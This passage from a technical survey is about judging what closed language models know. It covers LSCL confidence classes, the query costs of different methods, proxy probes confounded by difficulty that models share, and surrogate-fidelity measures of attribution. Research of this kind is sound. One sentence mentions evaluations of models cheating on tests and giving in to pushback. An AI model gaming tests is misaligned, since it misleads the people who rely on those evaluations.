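Sheng and colleagues turn the score into three classes, which they call "Know", "Sciolism" (superficial knowledge) and "Unknow". They divide the training scores into ten equal intervals. An interval counts as "Know" if over 90% of its answers are right, "Unknow" if under 20% are, and "Sciolism" otherwise. The software then searches for the two cutoffs on the network's predicted scores that best reproduce these classes.

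LSCL was tested on Chinese medical and financial exam questions with the open model Qwen2-7B and two closed models, Qwen-flash and Doubao-flash. The table gives the macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the three classes equally, so the many easy "Know" cases don't dominate. The third column shows results for a version that uses stated confidence when the target's probabilities are unavailable.

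| Target and subject | LSCL | LSCL with stated confidence | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 0.696 | 0.595 | 0.650 |
| Qwen-flash, medicine | 0.670 | 0.531 | 0.619 |
| Doubao-flash, medicine | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2-7B, finance | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.525 |
| Qwen-flash, finance | 0.678 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Doubao-flash, finance | 0.644 | 0.593 | 0.572 |

In five of the six cases, the best simpler method was to apply two cutoffs to the token probability. LSCL had a higher F1 than the best simpler method in all six, but lower accuracy in four. The version with stated confidence did worse than the token probability on all the medical questions. LSCL also needs about 26,000 labeled medical questions or 30,000 financial ones for training, far more than the several hundred labels in Sharma and colleagues' embedder experiments.

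The accuracy of the answers in each predicted class is a useful check, but most of the published figures for it contain errors. In five of the six cases, the figures for the true and the predicted classes imply different numbers of right answers for the same test. They agree only for Doubao-flash on finance, where 91% of the answers in the predicted "Know" class were right, compared with 82% of all answers. In the predicted "Unknow" class, 63% were right, more than the 49% in the middle class. A user who took "Unknow" literally would discard 232 answers, 146 of them right.

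### Does the LSCL score measure knowledge?

A more basic problem is that the formula itself gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one when the answer's probability is below 50%. On a question with four or more options, the most probable answer can have a probability of only 30%. It then scores 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong.

If a target's probabilities are well calibrated, answers with probability p are right a fraction p of the time, and their average score is p² + (1 − p)².

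| Target's probability for its answer | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The average score is not a reasonable measure of knowledge, because a target that cannot tell which of four options is right gets the same average score as a calibrated target that is 75% confident.

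In practice, the effect is probably small, because most of the targets' answers had probabilities near 1. Sheng and colleagues mention the 30% case and blame the poor results for "Unknow" on the small number of such examples. More examples would help the network predict the score, but a mistake could still score higher than a right answer with the same probability. A simple alternative for multiple-choice questions is to use the probability the target gives the correct option. If the top answer has a probability of 30% and is wrong, the correct option can have at most 30%, so the mistake can't score higher than a right answer with that probability.

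Even for confident answers, the score measures confidence and correctness on only one question in one format. A target that picks the right option through a lucky shortcut gets a high score, and LSCL doesn't reword or repeat the question to detect this.

### Calls needed for 100,000 facts

Most of these methods judge an answer the target has already given, so they must query the target about every fact. Probes on an embedder or on an open model's hidden states need target answers only for a training sample. The table lists the calls needed for 100,000 facts, including training. These counts are based on about 700 labels for the probes, as in Sharma and colleagues' smaller DBP100k sample, and 1,000 training answers for the follow-up method.

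| Method | Target's probabilities needed? | Calls to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's confidence in its own answers | no | 0 |
| Probe on an embedder or an open model's hidden states | no | about 700 |
| One direct question per fact | no | 100,000 |
| Mixture of stated confidence and Llama's | no | 100,000 |
| Llama trained to imitate the target | no | at least 101,000 |
| LSCL | yes, or stated confidence | 126,000 to 130,000 |
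| Answer and one repeat with an uncertain opening | no | 200,000 |
| Mixture with five samples | no | 500,000 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | no | 1 million |
| Answer and 50 follow-ups | yes | about 5.2 million |
| Answer and 50 follow-ups, ten text samples each | no | about 51 million |

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) introduced the method with one repeat in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, each question a second time and made its answer begin with "I am not sure but it could be". On one set of questions, the second answer matched 88% of the original answers that were right and 45% of those that were wrong. This costs a fifth as much as sampling ten answers.

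At GPT-4o's prices, 100,000 short yes/no questions cost about $14.50. Each follow-up has to repeat the question and the answer, so if it takes about 100 input tokens, 5 million follow-ups cost about $1,300. Asking fewer follow-ups would save most of this. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten follow-ups gave an AUC of about 90%, compared with 95% for all 50. The original follow-up method also can't run on models that hide their log-probabilities.

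These extra calls add little for a list of true facts like DBP100k, because a confidence score there mainly helps show which right answers may have been guesses. The scores are more useful when there is no answer key, as when a customer asks a new question and the software must determine whether the reply is reliable enough to use.

Questions the target has already answered can also help judge its later answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines existing confidence scores with the target's record on similar labeled questions. This method still needs an answer from the target to judge. To rank facts that nobody has asked the target about, an outsider needs a probe on a proxy's vectors or Llama's confidence in its own answers. Using Llama's confidence requires no calls to the target, but it gives the same ranking for GPT-4, Claude and every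 other target.

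## Does a proxy detect the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty?

Llama's confidence helps to rank GPT-4's answers, although a different company built Llama. A likely reason is that many questions are hard for both models. If the same explanation holds for text embedders and for an open model's hidden states, a good score for GPT-4o may say nothing particular about GPT-4o. The argument has four steps:

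1. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.
2. A proxy's vector for a question reflects much of what makes it hard for models in general, such as an obscure subject.
3. Training on the target's answers gives weight to anything that predicts them, whether or not it is peculiar to the target.
4. A probe can therefore score well on new facts by picking up only shared difficulty, the part of a question's hardness that is common to most models. Its score would then be no evidence about target-specific knowledge, which is what the target knows or lacks beyond what shared difficulty predicts.

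### How much difficulty models share

Models tend to fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder test. On the easier mix, all 15 models got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

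If two models each answer a share a of the questions correctly, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree on a share

2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the correlation between their correctness is 0.38, one is right and the other wrong on about 20% of the questions. Ashuach and colleagues found similar disagreement between open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 20% on factual questions and 25% on mathematical ones.

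Models also often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. Accurate models agree more often in these cases. On the estimation questions in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 after corrections for extreme values.

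The second step also has good support. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence embedder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. They chose a small embedder because it can register a question's topic and form but store few facts. It still reached AUCs of 67% to 83% on five sets of short factual questions. PEEK's best AUC for GPT-4o's direct answers, 82% on DBP100k, is within that range.

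### A thousand questions

An invented example shows how a predictor with no information about the target can get a high score. A target and an open model answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Open model right | Open model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 600 | 90 |
| Target wrong | 60 | 250 |

Suppose a researcher predicts the target's result on each question by copying the open model's. The predictions are right on the 600 questions that both models get right and the 250 that both get wrong, so their accuracy is 85%, compared with a majority baseline of 69%. Their AUC is 84%. But they are wrong on all 150 questions where the models differ, and they would be the same for any other target.

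A second predictor might be right on 45 of those 150 questions but make 45 mistakes on the other 850. Its accuracy would also be 85%, although it may have picked up something about the target. Researchers have to look at the disagreements separately to tell the two predictors apart.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues did this for open models in *Masked by Consensus*. They treat a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

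h ≈ z(public) ⊕ z(private)

The public part is what any model could extract from the question, such as its topic, and the private part is what is specific to the target model, such as whether it has recalled the answer. If the private part helps to predict correctness, a probe on the target's hidden states should do better than a probe on another model's.

The researchers used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). They trained probes on hidden states from every fifth layer and scored each probe once on all the test questions and once on only those where the target and the other model had opposite results.

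The probes were not retrained for the second score. Within the disagreements, the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so a probe trained only on them could learn to predict the other model's success and reverse that prediction, which would look like information about the target.

The table shows how many points higher the AUC is with the target's own hidden states than with those of the best other model, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen-3-32B, a larger model the researchers added as a check.

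| Target | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: disagreements | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreements | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.2 | +3.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +1.6 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Across the full set of questions, only Gemma's own hidden states have a clear advantage. On the disagreements, the target's own hidden states do better in 11 of the 12 cases, and nine of these differences are statistically significant. The advantage appears about a quarter to two fifths of the way up the network and grows in later layers, as expected if it reflects recall of particular facts.

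Mathematics gave a different result. On MATH, the target's own hidden states did slightly worse than another model's, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, even on the disagreements. On GSM1K, the best layers of the three smaller models did 9 to 15 points worse than the best other model, though each pair was compared on only about 140 to 220 questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question also depends on what the particular model remembers.

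The reported factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC that the target's own hidden states close. A rise in AUC from 50% to 52.5% would count as 5%.

Calculated from the published figures, the AUC of a linear probe on the target's own hidden states is roughly 71% to 80% across all the factual questions. On the questions where the target and a similar model disagree, it falls to between just under 50% and about 57%, and even the best layer gets no higher than the low 60s. The probe can barely predict the facts on which the two models differ, so most of its original score came from difficulty that they share.

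The disagreements are also an unusually harsh test for another model's hidden states. Any private signal in those states predicts that model's own success, and on these questions the target fails whenever that model succeeds. The gap is good evidence that private signals exist, but it overstates how much a proxy would lose in ordinary use, where the gap is close to zero.

Chen's study offers a related test that works on closed models, because it includes routers, programs that choose a model for each question. A router can beat the best single model only by predicting which model is right when they disagree. On the mix of easier tests, the best model scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%.

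Chen's simplest router, which used the words and subject of the question, captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two routers that were more flexible did worse than always using the best model. A fourth, based on GPT-5-mini, was given a summary of every model's strengths and chose the same model for every question. Chen concludes that a question's text is of little use for predicting which model will be right when strong models disagree. But the trained routers were trained on fewer than 480 questions, and the text might prove more useful with a larger training set.

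### One predictor for many models

If difficulty is mostly shared across models, the records of many models should help predict any one of them. *Generalized Correctness Models* tests this with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. One version is trained on the record of a single target and another on the records of eight models, including Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B. Both versions receive the question, the target's answer and the target's name. The table gives their AUCs on MMLU.

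| Target | Trained on the target's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (not one of the eight) | 87.6% | 87.7% |

The general predictor did at least as well on every target, including two whose records were not in its training data. It also beat the first figure in the Qwen3-8B row, which comes from a model trained to predict its own correctness. The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each of the others, and in practice other models' records are an easy source of extra data.

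Part of this success comes from reading the answers. When the predictors saw only the question, as a proxy for GPT-4o would, the general version was about 2 points more accurate than the version trained on one target. This smaller gain is more relevant to shared difficulty.

The paper's question-only comparison of Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. The two models were 77.6% and 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's success, but Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would work just as well.

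The target's identity matters somewhat. Removing the target's name from the prompt lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% for a version that saw the question and the chosen option. Models have different strengths by subject, and a predictor can learn these from labels. For example, if GPT-4o were unusually good at chess history, a probe could learn this because the embedder's vector encodes that a question is about chess. It is much harder to predict whether GPT-4o retained one particular game.

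Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can predict their own behavior, using 12 model versions and nine evaluations on topics such as giving in to pushback, cheating on tests and academic ability. The models predicted rates, such as the share of questions they would get right in each MMLU subject, rather than the result on a single fact. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

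| Source of the prediction | Academic ability | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates, averaged | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Other models' statements about themselves predicted the target's behavior better than its own statements did. Some of this advantage comes from averaging across models, which cancels out individual models' errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, so the answers seem to describe AI models in general.

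Blandfort and Pawar also estimate how much there is to know about a particular model. If r is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the model-specific share of the variation is

1 − (r/c)²

For academic ability the share is only about 0.04, while for some tests of how agents follow company policies it reaches 0.97. The 0.04 applies to whole subjects, not to single facts, so two models that both score 70% in biology may miss different questions.

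However, a model's statements can contain information about the model itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers predicted its later behavior better than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This test concerned the reasons for a choice, though, not which facts a model knows.

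Because different models tend to find the same questions difficult, a company can train a predictor on free answers from open models, add a few labels from the closed one, and use it again when the next version comes out. But if the predictor works equally well for a model it wasn't trained on, its success gives an auditor little evidence about GPT-4o specifically, and it will be least reliable where GPT-4o differs from other models.

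### Simpler predictors

A researcher may not need a proxy to measure shared difficulty. A few simple features of a fact already predict much of that difficulty, and a proxy should have to predict it better than they do.

Popularity is the most familiar measure of a question's difficulty. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages. Models recalled the correct answer for 5% of the subjects in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. In a sample with equal numbers from those two groups, ranking facts by group alone would predict correct recall with an AUC of about 79%. Including subjects from the middle of the range would lower the AUC. Errors based on real associations with the subject also rose from 1% to 14% between the same two groups, and popularity can't separate these errors from correct answers about equally popular subjects.

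The effect of popularity also depends on the model. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 supplied 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39% about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6% and 8% throughout. A researcher could estimate the slope of this relationship for the target model from a small sample.

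Whether a model knows a fact depends more directly on how often the fact appears in its training text than on page visits. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small model with a fully public training corpus, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia text in which they had marked every mention of a person, place or thing, then counted the passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. This count tracked accuracy better than page visits did, including for models trained on much broader text. The LMEnt models correctly answered 7.4% of PopQA questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

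Frequency still leaves much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer in training and forgot others that appeared over a thousand times. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), the frequency of a question's words predicted errors with an AUC of only about 60%. The model's own log-probabilities predicted them better.

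For GPT-4o, a researcher would have to count mentions in an open corpus and hope that OpenAI's training data is similar. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) does this for 32 open and proprietary models and warns that the results show only associations. The choice of measure also matters, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that entity counts in the open corpus Dolma correlate at only 0.29 with counts in Wikidata.

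Relation type may be the most serious rival explanation for PEEK's results, because its training and test facts have the same mix of relations. Seo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel, a collection of templated facts, was close to 0% or 100% for many relation types. One cause is incomplete answer keys. For example, the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong. A predictor can then learn that answers to "field of work" questions are usually marked wrong.

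Seo and colleagues then tested on relation types that were absent from the training data:

| Predictor of Llama-3-8B's answers | Same relation types | New relation types |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedder | 82.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama's own hidden states | 88.8% | 70.3% |

The embedder lost most of its advantage over chance. Llama's own hidden states lost about half of theirs, but their lead over the embedder grew from 6 to 13 AUC points. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the contribution of the model's own knowledge. This is approximate because AUC points don't add up exactly, but the change in the lead is large.

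A baseline for relation type can be very simple. If the target knows k of the n sampled facts with a given relation, the predicted chance for other facts of that type is

(k + mp) / (n + m)

where p is the share of all sampled facts that the target knows and m controls how strongly small samples move towards it. With p = 40% and m = 5, a relation with three known facts out of three gets 62.5% instead of 100%. The adjustment is essential for DBP100k, where a 0.1% sample provides little more than one training fact per relation type.

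When each relation has a single template, a relation may look hard only because its template is awkward. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) tried 20 templates for place of birth on the same 13-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 2.3% with "[S]'s starting point was" and 21.5% with "[S] was born and raised in", where [S] is the person's name.

Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to a list of its names and nouns. With these lists in place of the full questions, probes on the target's hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore comes from which things a question mentions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the number of tokens in a programming task also predicted success, with an AUC of 65.7%, compared with 88.1% for the model's hidden states.

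Hidden states add much more to the text in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on three small models with four baselines that used features such as a question's words, length and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, on Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the hidden states improved accuracy by at most 3 points over the best baseline. For Llama 3.2 3B, on PopQA and TriviaQA, they improved it by 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's improvement on the same questions. A result from one open model is therefore a poor guide to how much private information another model's hidden states contain.

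### Tests for target-specific knowledge

These findings suggest three tests for any proxy that is supposed to reveal what GPT-4o in particular knows.

The proxy should improve predictions beyond what the simple predictors achieve together. To test this, a researcher can fit a baseline with popularity, frequency, relation type and length, refit it with the probe's output added, and compare the two AUCs on the same test facts. Outperforming each predictor separately isn't enough, because an embedder's vector may simply combine all four. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies a similar check to hallucination detection methods, and on some datasets a plain text embedding does better than the detector.

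A probe trained on GPT-4o's labels should also predict GPT-4o better than a probe trained on another model's labels. The proxy, the facts and the training method all stay the same, and only the labels change. The test should run in both directions, as in this invented example:

| Labels used in training | AUC on GPT-4o's answers | AUC on Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 80% | 74% |
| Llama's | 78% | 77% |

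Matching labels average 78.5% and swapped labels average 76%, so the target-specific gain is 2.5 points. Using both directions matters because one model's labels may be noisier, which would make the probe trained on them worse for every target. Someone who saw only the 80% would not know that Llama's free labels already give 78%.

How strict this test is depends on the comparison model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares each model with another that has nearly identical knowledge, so that general differences between models aren't mistaken for self-knowledge. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini would be a stricter comparison than Llama, since Chen found that errors correlate more between models from the same company than between models from different companies. Another strong baseline is the share of several open models that know a fact. It requires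 no probe, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it could be hard to outperform.

Finally, after training on all the facts, the probe should do better than chance on those where GPT-4o and the comparison model differ. The score should again be AUC, because GPT-4o may be right on well over half of those facts.

This test needs far more facts than PEEK's test sets contain. With n disagreements split evenly between the two models, chance typically moves an AUC by about 1/√(3n). If the models disagreed on 20% of PEEK's 121 test facts from YAGO310, there would be about 24 disagreements, and chance would typically move the AUC by about 12 points. Detecting a true AUC of 55% four times out of five would take about 1,050 disagreements, or about 5,200 test facts at the same 20% rate. At GPT-4o's prices, that many short yes/no questions cost less than a dollar.

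Noisy labels make a failure on this test hard to interpret. Suppose two models know the same facts, but each label has an independent 8% chance of being wrong. The models would appear to disagree on about 15% of the facts, as in the thousand-question example, and no probe could predict which ones. Researchers should therefore ask about each fact several times, in different wordings, and count only the disagreements that persist.

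A probe's success can also mislead, because models differ in how they answer as well as in what they know. GPT-4o tends to judge unfamiliar statements false. If the comparison model tends to accept them, a probe could do well on the disagreements just by recognizing unfamiliar subjects. Including false statements in the test would reveal this, because GPT-4o's tendency to answer "false" makes it right on those statements instead of wrong.

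## Does agreement in answers imply agreement in internal workings?

Suppose a probe on Llama's hidden states passed all three tests and predicted GPT-4o's answers even on facts where GPT-4o differs from other models. Researchers would know that Llama's hidden states contain patterns that correlate with GPT-4o's answers. They still wouldn't know whether GPT-4o stores the fact about Mass Mental in the same kind of layer as Llama, or whether both models use the same words in the question to recall it.

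Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so matching answers can't show that two models work alike. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) exhaustively searched small networks, including some that compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It found many different sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits with different structures in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), such alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

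Outsiders can't see a closed model's internal workings, but they can test more than its answers. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues, compares both the answers models give and the parts of the prompt those answers depend on.

### What two log-probabilities reveal

As shown earlier, subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the constant C. For a question with the answers "true" and "false", this gives the log-odds ℓ:

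ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · v, with v = u(true) − u(false)

A single log-probability is not a linear function of the hidden state z, because C depends on z through every token in the vocabulary. The difference ℓ is linear in z, because v is fixed for a given model. But different hidden states can give the same ℓ. If v were (1, 0), for example, the hidden states (2, 5) and (2, −3) would both give ℓ = 2, even though their second coordinates differ.

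Removing a sentence from the prompt changes the hidden state from z to z′. The resulting change in the log-odds is the sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = z · v − z′ · v = Δz · v = |Δz| |v| cos θ

Here Δz = z − z′, and θ is the angle between Δz and v. A removal can move the hidden state far without affecting the answer if the movement is at right angles to v. An outsider can observe Δℓ but not the separate factors.

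In this invented example, two models read a three-sentence passage and judge whether cars can use the Alder Bridge. Both start with log-odds of 4.0 in favor of "true".

| Sentence removed | Model A: log-odds left | Model A: attribution | Model B: log-odds left | Model B: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge has carried two lanes of cars since 1931." | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| "Drivers pay a toll of two dollars." | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
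| "It is painted green." | 4.1 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but model A relies mostly on the lanes and model B mostly on the toll. The squared correlation between their attributions is only 0.06.

### Four measures of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues call the open model a surrogate, another word for proxy. All their measures use r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other.

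- **Prediction fidelity** compares the log-odds of the proxy and the target across many prompts: r²(ℓ_proxy, ℓ_target).
- **Attribution fidelity** compares the effects of removing the same pieces of text: r²(Δℓ_proxy, Δℓ_target).
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares an internal quantity in both models. It can be the size of the change |Δz|, its alignment cos θ, or the attention weights, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token.
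- **Cross-level fidelity** compares an internal quantity in the proxy with the target's attributions.

Measuring mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models, so nobody outside OpenAI can do it for GPT-4o. The other three need only log-probabilities from the target model.

The linear maps described earlier give a reason to use r². Suppose z_target ≈ A z_proxy, and A also relates the two models' true–false directions, so that Aᵀv_target ≈ c v_proxy. Then ℓ_target ≈ c ℓ_proxy, and r² is close to 1. A low r² therefore rules out an accurate map of this kind. Because r² tests only one direction, a high value isn't enough to establish such a map.

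### Results for eleven models

The eleven models come from four families. Chlenski and colleagues ran five themselves: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the other six through hosted interfaces and treated them as closed. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models.

The main test uses 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ, each with a Wikipedia passage. Removing one sentence at a time gave 27,516 altered prompts. The researchers also used WinoGrande, ANLI (whether one text supports or contradicts another) and RACE (school reading comprehension). The table gives medians over pairs of models.

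| Test | Prediction, all 55 pairs | Attribution, all 55 pairs | Prediction, 30 open–closed pairs | Attribution, 30 open–closed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences removed | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, single words removed | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, hardest round | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

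ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and use a generalized form of r², so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, so the models agree moderately about which sentences matter. Random variation in the hosted models' outputs explains almost none of the disagreement. GPT-4o's attributions correlate at 0.953 between repeated runs, and correcting every pair for this noise raises the median fidelity only to 0.455.

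Some agreement could arise without either model responding to what a sentence means. To measure this, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, from prompts that had the same correct answer and the same answer from each model. This left an r² of 0.175, mostly because removing the question moves every model away from its answer. When they counted only sentences from the passage, the real attribution fidelity was 0.404 and the shuffled one was 0.017, so the models do respond in similar ways to the passage's content.

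By contrast, average attention weights agree at 0.904 between open models, yet they explain only 0.002 of the variation in another model's attributions. Anyone who compared only attention patterns would conclude that the models work in nearly the same way.

The 0.002 slightly understates how much attention explains, because attention weights are never negative, while attributions can be. A sentence that is strong evidence against an answer may receive a lot of attention. When the researchers ignored the sign, attention explained 0.20 of the variation in the size of attributions, or about 0.14 for passage sentences alone. The distance the proxy's hidden state moves when a sentence is removed explained more, 0.425 for passage sentences. An open model's internals thus contain some information about how much a sentence matters to another model, but little about which answer the sentence supports.

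Models from the same company can also respond differently to the same prompt change. On 400 ANLI items, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.838. But when Chlenski and colleagues replaced the general instructions at the start of the prompt with each of ten alternatives, the resulting shifts in the two models' log-odds had an average r² of only 0.095.

### Agreement on the answer inflates prediction fidelity

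The November 2026 version of *Surrogate Fidelity* adds the qualification that a high r² on BoolQ can arise solely because capable models give positive log-odds to most questions whose answer is "true" and negative log-odds to most whose answer is "false".

Suppose two models each give log-odds that average +5 for true items and −5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that the two models' deviations from these averages are unrelated. With equal numbers of true and false items, the correlation between the models' log-odds is 25/26, so r² is 0.92, but the correlation within either class is zero.

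For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² is 0.66 over all the prompts, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two classes. The median r² for all 55 pairs of models is also lower within each class than over all the prompts.

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs where prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
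| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

In the last two rows, the models always agree on the answer, so prediction fidelity can only reflect whether they are more confident about the same items. Attribution fidelity is hardly affected by the mix of true and false items, because subtracting the log-odds after a removal from the log-odds before it cancels any constant difference between the classes.

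The original claim that models agree more about answers than about the evidence for them therefore depends on pooling the two classes. Attribution fidelity is still far from perfect in all these groups, and high prediction fidelity doesn't guarantee high attribution fidelity.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.94, so pairs that agree most on answers also tend to agree most on evidence. Some of this correlation may be due to the smallest Qwen model, which appears in ten of the pairs and agrees poorly with the other models on both measures.

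### When Qwen can stand in for GPT-4o

An auditor can't tell from an average over thousands of prompts whether to trust a proxy's explanation of one particular answer. Using Qwen 2.5 14B as the proxy for GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues looked for a sign that would identify in advance the prompts where the proxy's explanation can be trusted.

The sign they found is how strongly Qwen's own answer depends on a single sentence. For each passage sentence i, they compute

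s_i = Δℓ_i × sign(ℓ)

The value s_i is positive if the sentence supports Qwen's answer. The largest s_i is Qwen's support for that prompt. In the bridge example, model A has a support of 3.0. The calculation uses nothing from GPT-4o.

On the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. The r² of their attributions was 0.57 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. In the first group, choosing a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's top sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success therefore doesn't require a language model.

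The same pattern held for the other five hosted models, with matches of 76% to 86% on the favorable prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest. Unlike support, Qwen's confidence did not predict a higher match. On the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, the median match over the six targets was 57%, compared with 61% on the rest. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for instance when several sentences state the same thing.

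Qwen answered "true" to more than four fifths of the favorable prompts, and the method worked much less well when Qwen answered "false". A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences one at a time cannot reveal. Qwen would also give an auditor little help in explaining a mistake that GPT-4o makes and other models avoid. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence on only 40% to 49% of the favorable prompts, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer.

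### Checking a proxy before using it

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with screen-and-apply, a method for explaining an expensive model's answers cheaply. One standard technique, LIME, makes many copies of a prompt with different parts missing, records the model's answer to each, and fits a weighted sum that predicts those answers from the parts that remain. Large weights mark influential parts. With 1,000 copies per prompt, explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts takes 50,000 queries and can cost over $100.

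Screen-and-apply uses a small open model to answer the altered copies instead, but only after two checks:

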